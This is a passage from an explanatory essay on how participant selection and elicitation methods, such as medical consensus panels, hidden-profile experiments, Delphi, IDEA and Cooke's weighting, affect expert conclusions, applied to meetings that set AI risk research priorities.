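The effects appeared only in subgroups. Among pairs who had three to 11 keywords in common beforehand, talking raised the share from an estimated 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six more keywords per scientist, as many as a single paper normally has. Pairs with fewer or more keywords in common showed no clear change. Lane and colleagues' theory predicted this pattern, because people with little in common struggle to understand each other and people with a lot in common have little to teach each other. But they tested many combinations, and for scientists in the same field who talked, their model predicts about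 minus 2.2 citations of each other's work, which is impossible.

They also report that same-room pairs were more likely to publish in imaging journals (21% versus 6%). The conversations may have drawn people towards the subject of the event. However, the figures apparently cover only pairs who published together. The organisers assigned rooms at random, but which pairs went on to publish was not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

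The experiment could not measure the event's overall influence, because every participant heard about imaging and could apply for the same money. If the event or the money led 400 people to work on imaging, comparing rooms would not show it. At a meeting on AI risk, the host's choice of subject and any funding that follows, such as the grants after Puerto Rico, could easily matter more than who talks to whom.

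### Conferences that choose their participants

The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences, are closer to closed meetings. The organisers choose between 80 and 150 applicants, who spend a week at a remote site. According to Wikipedia's *Gordon Research Conferences*, contributions are off the record, and participants may not refer to the conference in publications.

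*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied 1,254 people who attended 15 biology conferences between 1992 and 1995. It matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had not attended but had similar topics, experience and publication records. Attending raised later collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never worked with another attendee, and by 19.5% among those who had. The estimate for all attendees together was slightly negative and not significant, which is odd because the two groups make up the whole sample.

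The results also depend heavily on the method. People who seek new collaborators are more likely to apply, so Chai and Freeman corrected for this by predicting attendance from distance to the venue, years of experience and similarity to the typical attendee. Without the correction, the estimated effect for people with no earlier ties was a 10.5-fold increase rather than a 9.4% increase. The correction works only if these three factors affect collaboration solely through attendance, but experience, at least, probably affects how people collaborate whether or not they attend.

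When they looked at research topics, they compared attendees only with each other. Those who already resembled the typical attendee were more likely to publish on the conference's main themes afterwards, but this could easily have happened without the conference.

Their interviews with 18 life scientists are more suggestive. A British molecular biologist described lacking confidence in a theory until a Harvard speaker's talk about something "utterly different" made a few experiments seem worthwhile. A French scientist had learned about microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, long before anyone published on them. Keyword counts across hundreds of people could easily miss such changes of direction, although scientists may remember a good story better than the dull reasons for their choices.

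Organisers can influence collaboration through the timetable as well as the guest list. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *The Science of Scialog* (2022) describes a study of four series of the organisation's own conferences, in which Emma Zajdela and colleagues found that well-designed interactions help scientists form collaborations. In Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022), Zajdela says conference design can therefore affect "the direction of scientific inquiry". This is plausible, but there is reason for caution because the average pair's topics barely changed in the Harvard follow-up.

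### The AI safety community outside the meeting room

People in AI safety learn much of what they learn from each other outside meetings. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the community through its web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The groups were interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), longtermism and the study of human extinction.

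In their account, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover the field on a forum, get career advice from its members and enter a competition that rewards work on the problems they consider important. Her work would add to the literature that attracts other students. Members also work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, this "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

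If this is right, people may absorb the community's agenda long before anyone invites them to a meeting, and those who miss the meeting can find the same ideas online. A list from a closed meeting would then mostly reflect what the community already thought. But the study does not compare the community's members with similar researchers outside it. Some members may have joined because they were already worried about extinction, so it is hard to tell how much the forums and prizes changed what anyone worked on.

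Members of the community also disagree more than this account might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. This doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues, because people can disagree about one question and still ignore others.

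Later writers disagree about how much the community's separateness matters. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the 2024 study and says this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is more ambivalent, arguing that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

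Checking by outsiders should be one of those strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reviewed ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in a pilot and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was tiny and one person coded it. There was also no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so the problem may not be specific to AI safety.

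Academic publishing may not be a neutral alternative either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing the 2024 study, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

### How far the results apply to small closed meetings

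No comparable causal study of an AI safety meeting appears to exist, and the results from other fields apply only in part. Large conferences seem to affect collaboration mainly by introducing people who would not otherwise have met. The effect may be weaker at a small meeting where many guests already know each other.

Small selective events can still have large effects of other kinds. Campos and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors increased their publications and their success in winning grants. But the workshop was designed to advance careers, and a meeting that drafts research priorities may not have the same effect.

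Like the Harvard experiment, the conference studies cannot detect effects that reach attendees and non-attendees equally. For example, if a meeting recommends research on deepfakes and a funder then offers grants for that research to everyone, both groups might move into the subject equally fast, and comparing them would show no effect.

Small meetings are also hard to study statistically. The workshop on AI security had 14 participants, who form

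14 × 13 / 2 = 91

pairs. At the rate for same-room pairs at Harvard, 0.28%, that would give about a quarter of a joint grant application, or one for every four such workshops. AI researchers may collaborate more readily than doctors, but a study would still need to pool many meetings or follow each person's topics instead of counting pairs.

Chai and Freeman wanted to compare people who attended a Gordon conference with people who had been accepted and did not come, but they could not get the data because the organisers were concerned about privacy. Organisers of AI safety meetings presumably know who declined their invitations, so they could make a similar comparison. They would need to record why each person declined, since someone who fell ill is a much better match for the attendees than someone who thought the subject was not worth studying.

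## Controlled experiments on who sits on a panel and how it talks

Researchers have to put the same questions to panels with different members to learn whether a different guest list would have produced a different conclusion, because following people after a meeting can't show this. Medical researchers have made this comparison most directly, because many clinical guidelines on when to use a treatment rely on expert panels where published trials leave gaps.

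Such a panel usually works through a long questionnaire of short patient descriptions. Each member privately rates how appropriate a treatment would be for each case, often on a scale from 1 to 9. The members then meet, compare their own ratings with the spread of everyone else's, discuss the differences with a facilitator and privately rate each case again. Other panels do all of this by post, using the Delphi method.

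### Twenty English panels

Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, analysed an English experiment with 346 participants in 20 groups. Sixteen groups met in person and four worked only by post. All participants rated cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants as treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. The questionnaire had 64 statements, for example that CBT is a good way to improve physical functioning in a patient with irritable bowel syndrome who seems depressed. A group's overall rating of each statement was the median of its members' ratings.

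The researchers varied three things among the groups that met. Half the groups contained only family doctors, while the other half also had mental health professionals, who made up about five of the 11 members. Half the groups received a systematic review of the research. Half assumed the resources that Britain's National Health Service actually had, and the other half assumed ideal ones. This gave eight combinations, with two groups for each. The four postal groups, with about 42 people each, differed only in their mix of professions. They all received the review and assumed realistic resources.

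The researchers invited people from national random samples rather than from an organiser's contacts. Only about 7% of those invited to a meeting took part, and 9% of those invited to a postal group. The family doctors who accepted were typical of English family doctors in age and sex but may have differed in other ways. The researchers filled each meeting with the first 14 people to accept, so assignment to groups was not entirely random.

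### How much profession mattered

The two professions disagreed before any discussion. The table shows how much higher (+) or lower (−) family doctors rated each treatment for patients with chronic fatigue syndrome than mental health professionals did. The figures combine the coefficients of Carpenter and colleagues' two statistical models, one for the first ratings and one for how the ratings changed.

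| Treatment | Gap before discussion | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Behavioural therapy | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Antidepressants | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The gaps did not close much because people moved only part of the way towards their group. For every point by which someone's first rating exceeded the group's median, the second rating dropped by about 0.3 points. On that basis alone, the gap on CBT would have shrunk from 1.21 points to 0.85. But the mental health professionals also warmed to CBT by 0.12 points more than the family doctors did, so the final gap was

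1.21 × 0.70 + 0.12 ≈ 0.97.

Seeing each other's ratings and reasons reduced the largest disagreement by only about a fifth. The professions moved slightly further apart on brief psychodynamic therapy, because the mental health professionals lowered their ratings by 0.21 points and the family doctors did not change theirs.

A gap of 1.2 points is modest on a nine-point scale but large compared with the differences between colleagues, since people's average ratings within a profession had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. If mental health professionals took half the seats on a panel of family doctors, the panel's mean rating of CBT would rise by about 0.6 points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. That could decide a borderline case but would rarely turn a clear rejection into an endorsement.

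Carpenter and colleagues found no significant overall difference between mixed groups and groups of only family doctors, and they concluded that family doctors gave similar ratings in both. If so, specialists change a panel's verdict by voting, not by persuading the other members. But the test may have missed changes in the family doctors' ratings because it combined all four treatments. The specialists liked two of the treatments more than the family doctors did and two less, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

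Age and sex had smaller effects. Women, but not men, raised their ratings by about 0.3 points when they assumed ideal resources. Older participants were less favourable towards treating chronic fatigue syndrome than irritable bowel syndrome, and a 20-year age difference widened that gap by about 0.3 points. Some participants doubted that chronic fatigue syndrome existed, and this view may have been more common among older ones. After seeing the group's ratings, women moved slightly more than men in favour of treating back pain and irritable bowel syndrome.

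The researchers tested 18 such combinations in each model without adjusting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce on average

18 × 0.05 = 0.9

false findings per model. The result on women and resources (p = 0.031) could easily be one of these. The differences between professions over treatments (p < 0.001) almost certainly are not. Carpenter and colleagues themselves thought that age and sex would matter only at the margin.

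### Agreement and evidence

In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured members' average distance from their group's median in the 16 groups that met. The mix of professions made no significant difference to this distance, which suggests that how strongly a panel agrees is a poor guide to who was on it. The literature review and the assumption about resources made no significant difference either. Members agreed more closely on CBT and behavioural therapy than on the other two treatments, and more closely about depressed patients than about other patients.

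Hutchings and colleagues call the method robust for this reason, but the result covers only how much panelists disagree. Three people who rate a treatment 3, 4 and 5 disagree as much as three who rate it 6, 7 and 8, yet their average ratings are three points apart. Likewise, two panels with very different views could each publish a list that reports strong consensus.

Medical researchers can at least compare some panel verdicts with published evidence. The 16 groups' ratings matched that evidence in only 51% of scenarios. They matched it more often when the group had received the literature review and when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. Groups of family doctors also matched it more often than mixed groups did, which is evidence against the assumption that a wider mix of people gives more accurate answers. Perhaps the specialists in the mixed groups trusted their own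 experience more than the trials, but the comparison doesn't show whether they did.

Groups given the literature review also shifted about 0.16 points more in favour of treatment between rounds than groups without it. Carpenter and colleagues state the reverse in their discussion, but their results table is clear. Whoever writes such a review has some power over the outcome, because the same result can be made to look strong or weak. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) describes a test in which members of health authorities rated their support for a breast-screening programme. Their support averaged 79% when they read that the programme cut the relative risk by 34%, and 38% when they read that it cut the absolute risk by 0.06%. Both risk figures came from the same trial, and only three of 140 people said they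 had noticed.

### What other panels found

Studies repeatedly find that panelists' professions influence their ratings. In one comparison that Murphy and colleagues review, a panel of surgeons rated gall bladder removal as appropriate in 29% of cases, while a mixed panel of doctors rated it as appropriate in 13%. In another, doctors who performed a procedure rated it on average one point higher than primary care doctors on the same panels did, a difference close to the largest gap in the English experiment. The doctors who performed coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, considered it appropriate in 58% of cases, compared with 23% for the primary care doctors.

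Coronary angioplasty, which widens blocked arteries, was an exception. Surgeons who did not perform it approved it for more cases than the cardiologists who performed it. So people usually, but not always, favour their own work.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 comparisons of people within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. It found that practitioners tend to favour the procedures they perform. People whose work would have to meet a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. AI developers are in that position when they help decide which safety tests they must pass. The review found no clear pattern by country and little general evidence about any personal characteristic other than specialty.

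Overlapping teams of London researchers produced both reviews and the experiment, so these sources are not fully independent. But other teams did most of the studies in the reviews, and the pattern holds for surgeons, heart specialists and chiropractors.

Murphy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why specialists favour their own treatments. Specialists may know the evidence on a treatment better, or they may know too little about the alternatives. An organiser should want specialists on the panel if the first explanation is right, but should limit their share of the seats if the second is. In *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, from a set of reviews for the World Health Organization, Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) accept that a panel's composition changes its recommendations but point out that this does not show which composition gives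 the best ones. They recommend broad panels mainly on grounds of logic and other organisations' experience. Britain's guideline agency, NICE, compromised at the time by letting outside experts join the discussion but not vote.

Murphy and colleagues think the evidence suggests, on balance, that varied groups make better decisions, but much of it comes from business teams, and some studies found that conflict between members did harm. Mixed panels may also agree less. In a comparison of panels on spinal manipulation, chiropractors agreed on 63% of cases after discussion, while a mixed panel agreed on 36%. The English experiment found no such difference, perhaps because family doctors disagree more about psychological treatments than chiropractors do about their main technique.

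### Who speaks and who gives way

Being invited to a panel doesn't guarantee much influence over its discussion. *Guideline panel social dynamics influence the development of clinical practice recommendations* (2024), a review of 12 studies from six countries, found that chairs, co-chairs and specialists in research methods took up at least a third of the discussion time. Patients' representatives contributed least, so adding patients to a panel could change the discussion very little. In groups with several professions, men and physicians tended to speak more.

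Murphy and colleagues report a similar pattern in six medical consensus conferences. About a third of the members took part throughout, a third now and then, and a third said little. People with higher status and more relevant expertise spoke more. Participants rated the contribution of the most expert members at 4.75 out of 5 and that of the least expert at 2.89.

The people who talk most in a group do not always influence it most. In a laboratory exercise, groups ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the moon. People believed that the most talkative members had the most influence, but the members with the best answers did. That exercise had a correct solution. Other experiments used two judgement tasks that had none, and groups whose members had similar status tended to follow the majority. When status differed widely, a model that gave higher-status members more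 weight fitted the results best on one task but did no better than majority rule on the other.

Less specialised members also move towards the group's view more readily. Across four heart and artery procedures, primary care doctors moved towards the panel's first median more than the other doctors did (p = 0.03). This may be sensible, since they had the least direct experience of the procedures. But if an organiser invites generalists to balance the specialists, the panel can lose some of that balance between the first and second ratings.

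The 2024 review also found a "yes" bias, a tendency to agree with positive statements, which take less mental effort than negative ones. This finding and the ones on speaking time rest on few studies, most of which probably observed real meetings without changing anything. They show who talked, but not whether a guideline would have been different if others had talked more.

### Facts that only one member knows

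Even a well-chosen panel can fail to use what its members know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which each member's facts favour one option but the group's combined facts favour another.

On a hypothetical panel, a psychiatrist, a teacher and an online forum moderator have to recommend research on either harm to chatbot users' mental health or the theft of AI models. All three have read a briefing that gives three reasons to put theft first. Each also knows, from her own work, two reasons to put mental health first that the others have not heard. All the reasons are equally strong.

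| | Reasons for mental health | Reasons for theft |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 2 of her own | 3 from the briefing |
| Teacher | 2 of her own | The same 3 |
| Moderator | 2 of her own | The same 3 |
| Whole panel | 6 | 3 |

Each member arrives with three reasons to choose theft and two to choose mental health, and so prefers theft. If the members shared everything they knew, they would have six reasons for mental health and three for theft, and would choose mental health.

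Now suppose that each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given reason she knows. Three people can bring up a reason from the briefing, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

A private reason has only a 0.30 chance of being mentioned. On average the panel hears 3 × 0.66 ≈ 2.0 reasons for theft and 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 for mental health, so the discussion sounds evenly balanced even though there are twice as many reasons for mental health.

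The psychiatrist would change her mind if she heard at least two of the other members' four private reasons. The chance of that is

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three. A bigger panel makes the imbalance worse. With eight people who have all read the briefing, the chance that someone mentions a given reason from it rises to 94%, while a private reason stays at 30%.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each student read only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each group still had the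 full information between them, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions people already had. Afterwards, students remembered more good points about the winner, most of which the whole group had known from the start. An initial split between the two weaker candidates did not help, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to make groups share more information. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite the scattered facts had started with at least two members who preferred him.

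The result has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when all members had all the information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave the members common goals and paid them for good choices, but most groups still chose the inferior option, so low stakes don't explain the failure. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, found the same habit in teams of three physicians, who were more likely to discuss facts about a patient that all three knew, and brought them up earlier.

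Researchers disagree about why groups miss the best option, and the remedy depends on the cause. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, which suggests that getting people to say more would help. But in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people who read a discussion containing all the facts still hardly ever found the best option. Their explanation is that people judge new information in line with the preference they already have. If that is right, a chair who gets everybody to speak will solve only part of the problem.

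Familiarity among members may help a group, which complicates the usual criticism of meetings where everyone knows everyone. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of only strangers did best when all members had the same clues, but groups with at least two people who knew each other did best when important clues were scattered among members. A host who brings in outsiders for their special knowledge may therefore need to let them get to know the others first. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, assigning someone to argue against the favoured option improved decisions but caused more personal conflict.

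### From treatments to lists of AI risks

A meeting on AI risks often has to decide which topics belong on a list, and few of the medical experiments involved that kind of task. The closest example comes from Murphy and colleagues' review. Two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians each listed the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to communicate. The two patient groups had 52% of situations in common, while the clinicians' list had only 37% in common with the patients' lists.

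So the clinicians missed things that mattered to patients, but about half of the content varied even between groups of the same kind. Panels that rated a fixed set of items were much more consistent. Two panels that rated the same uses of coronary angiography four years apart put 82 of 96 uses (85%) in the same category. If AI experts resemble these groups, inviting different people would change which risks a panel comes up with more than how it scores a fixed list. Some of the change would be due to chance, and organisers could measure how much by running parallel panels.

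Rankings can also be unstable. Two groups of 27 doctors chose similar priorities for women's health, but "healthy weight" came first in one group, with 22% of the votes, and near the bottom in the other, with 5%. That difference would matter to a funder who could pay for only three topics.

Hidden profiles should do less damage while a group is collecting topics, because a single mention is enough to add one. Each participant in the workshop on AI security could propose projects that nobody else had thought of. Hidden profiles can do more damage when the group cuts the list or needs 90% of participants to agree, because a risk that one person understands well then competes with risks that everybody has read about, and that person has to convince nearly all the others.

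When a panel has no outcomes to check its judgments against, its members can agree without evidence. At a Canadian conference on caesarean births, the panel fully or partly agreed on 104 scenarios, 73 of which had no good research behind them. The lack of outcomes may also increase the pressure to conform. In an experiment with mock juries, exchanging information had more influence when jurors worked out a victim's actual losses, while pressure from other people's opinions had more influence when they decided on a punishment. Deciding whether job losses deserve more research than engineered viruses involves both kinds of question. Private ratings are therefore at least as useful for AI risks as for medicine.

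AI specialists probably favour their own subjects, as doctors do, but the size of the effect could be quite different. The English researchers sampled ordinary practitioners at random. Organisers of AI meetings often invite people because of their published views, and anyone who wanted to stack a panel could easily look those views up. On the other hand, AI researchers can change subjects more easily than doctors can change specialties, so they may be less attached to one approach. The results may not extend very far even within medicine. Fretheim and colleagues found no studies of how a panel's composition affects recommendations on public health, where the questions are broader and more political than whether to operate.

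Organisers could test some of this cheaply. To check for the "yes" bias, they could ask half the participants whether a risk belongs on the list and the other half whether it can be left off. To test for hidden profiles, they could take real reports of AI incidents, give some to everyone and others to only one person each, and compare how many of each kind reach the final text. The organisers would know what information the group had, so they could see how much of it the group used without having to know which risk is worst.

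## How structured methods of collecting expert judgement compare

After choosing a panel, an organiser has to decide how its members will state their views and how to combine those views. Open discussion leaves both decisions to the participants, while structured elicitation follows a fixed procedure. The designers of these procedures mostly wanted to correct errors that people make in groups, such as deferring to a senior colleague, or alone, such as overconfidence. They paid less attention to who should be on the panel, so a procedure can work as intended and still give a result that depends on who was invited.

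### Discussion, private estimates and questionnaires

In an open discussion, people meet, talk and settle on an answer, often without first writing down what they think. Suppose seven people are estimating how many AI models thieves will steal in the next five years, and a famous researcher begins by suggesting 20. The others may adjust their estimates from 20 instead of starting from what they know, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A junior colleague whose own estimate was three may keep quiet because of the researcher's status, or because everyone else seems to agree. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, add that groups tend to want a quick decision, so they pursue only one line of thought.

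In the nominal group technique, members still discuss the question together, but they give private estimates before and after the discussion, as in the medical panels that met in person. The organiser takes the average or median of the final estimates. When the task is to produce ideas, members usually read out their written ideas one at a time before the group discusses them. Making the first estimates privately protects people from anchoring on each other's answers, and because the final estimates are also private, nobody has to defend them in front of the others. A senior or persuasive person can still dominate the discussion.

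The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated anonymous questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons. Status matters much less because nobody knows who gave which answer. Conformity is harder to remove, since everyone can see what most people answered. Murphy and colleagues found clear evidence that repeated rounds bring people's answers closer together, but could not tell whether this makes the group more accurate.

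Organisers of a Delphi also have some freedom in deciding what counts as agreement. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have set the consensus threshold anywhere from 51% to 80%.

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines parts of these methods. As Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe it, the steps are:

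1. The organisers recruit a varied group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a best estimate and a range that probably contains the true value.
3. The organisers show the experts how their estimates compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of any different readings of the question.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

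In step 2, the experts consider the lowest and highest plausible values before they give a best estimate. This reduces overconfidence, because people who start with a best estimate tend to put too narrow a range around it. The experts also don't have to agree on a final answer, so they face less pressure to conform than in a meeting that has to produce one text. But the facilitator can influence which evidence they discuss, and the organisers still write the questions.

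### Cooke's model

These methods usually count every final estimate equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know the limits of their knowledge. This mainly corrects for overconfidence, but it also stops reputation from determining whose estimate counts most.

The organisers first write calibration questions from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. An expert gives three values for each question. For example, if the question is how many security flaws people reported in a program last year, an expert who answers 40, 100 and 300 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is 40 or less, a 50% chance that it is 100 or less, and a 95% chance that it is 300 or less.

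The three values divide all possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the four ranges in about those proportions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability of range i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into it. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, have a D at least this large. Statisticians can read it off a standard distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

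Cooke also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is

weight = calibration × information,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

In an invented example, three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud. Their estimates imply different chances that losses will exceed $50 billion.

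| Expert | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Chance that losses exceed $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59.0% | 20% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 80% |
| Chloe | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 40.7% | 30% |

Ben gave narrow ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside the limits that should have contained about nine. His mismatch is

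D = 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) ≈ 15.0,

and a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly only about twice in a thousand times. With equal weights, the group's estimate is

(20 + 80 + 30) / 3 ≈ 43%.

With Cooke's weights it is

0.590 × 20 + 0.003 × 80 + 0.407 × 30 ≈ 24%.

A funder that supports research only on events with at least a one-in-three chance of happening would fund work on fraud if the experts' estimates were weighted equally, but not if they were weighted by Cooke's method.

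Ben's information score was twice Ana's, but this hardly helped him. Cooke designed the scores so that calibration dominates and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. An expert therefore can't gain much influence by sounding certain.

The disadvantage is that the weights can reduce a large panel to very few people. Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. In at least 12 of them, the most common version of the model gave the same result as the single best expert. The choice of calibration questions can also determine who that expert is. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) took a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions and recalculated the weights many times, each time using only 13 of the questions.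 Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were left out. So the result may depend more on which calibration questions are chosen than on which experts are invited.

### Tournaments and adversarial collaboration

In a forecasting tournament, organisers publish questions with clear deadlines, and many people submit probabilities and update them as news comes in. The organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known. They often use the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is

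(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a certain AI law will pass, a 30% chance of a major model theft and a 60% chance that a company will delay a product. If the law passes and neither of the other events happens, her average score is

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.16.

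Somebody who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Awarding a prize only for first place can undo the incentive to be honest, because the best way to win may be to make an extreme forecast and hope it comes true.

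Tournaments can also be open to people whom no organiser would have thought to invite. Colson and Cooke mention a tournament on current events run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The winning team, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, started with more than 3,000 ordinary citizens and used their results to pick a small group of "superforecasters". However, the organisers choose the questions, so a risk they have not thought of gets no forecasts.

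Adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, is for people who already disagree. The opponents write down what each side believes, then agree on a test and on which results would count against each side before anyone knows the outcome. A neutral person may help design or run the test. The opponents publish the result together, including any remaining disagreements. This makes it harder for each side to choose tests that favour its own view or to explain away an unwelcome result. But somebody has to choose the opponents, and a debate between two camps can leave out a third position.

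### Head-to-head tests

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups. Eleven groups used each of four methods: ordinary meetings, the nominal group technique, Delphi, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer. Each group estimated ten percentages. For one of them, students were told that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the percentage in 2000.

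| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

The differences were not statistically significant overall, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and never significantly less accurate. Markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and never more accurate. None of the eight experts who predicted the results beforehand expected meetings to do better than any of the structured methods.

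Averaging the estimates people made before they interacted was nearly as good as the more elaborate methods. Only Delphi improved on that average by a statistically significant amount. An organiser who is short of time could therefore do fairly well by averaging private estimates and skipping the discussion.

The students were equals and had roughly the same general knowledge, which probably helped the meetings. A meeting on AI risk may include rival companies, possible funders and people with very different expertise. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to have a larger advantage in such cases but did not test this. In their study, participants liked nominal groups best and markets least. They had the most confidence in answers from Delphi and the least in answers from meetings, even though they rated meetings as cooperative.

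Earlier research favours Delphi more clearly. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted studies that compared it with other methods. Delphi was better than an average of independent estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It was better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two of the group discussion studies because they had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left three in which Delphi was better and one in which it was worse. Such counts give small studies as much weight as large ones. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original method, for example in how expert the participants are.

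Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. A later field experiment in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found that markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. Replacing open discussion with a structured method therefore seems to matter more than which structured method is used.

### What the IDEA test says about reputation

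Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared the answers with real measurements. Of the 58 people who completed the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate. The typical group's ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, close to the ideal of 80%. All eight groups used IDEA, so the study can't show whether another method, or simply a second look at the questions, would have worked as well.

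The study also tested common reasons for inviting someone. Years of experience and self-rated expertise were almost unrelated to accuracy. Peers had not recommended the most accurate and best calibrated participants. Women were much better calibrated than men (their ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61%), although their ranges were somewhat wider. If AI experts are similar, an organiser who invites the best-known people may not get the best forecasts.

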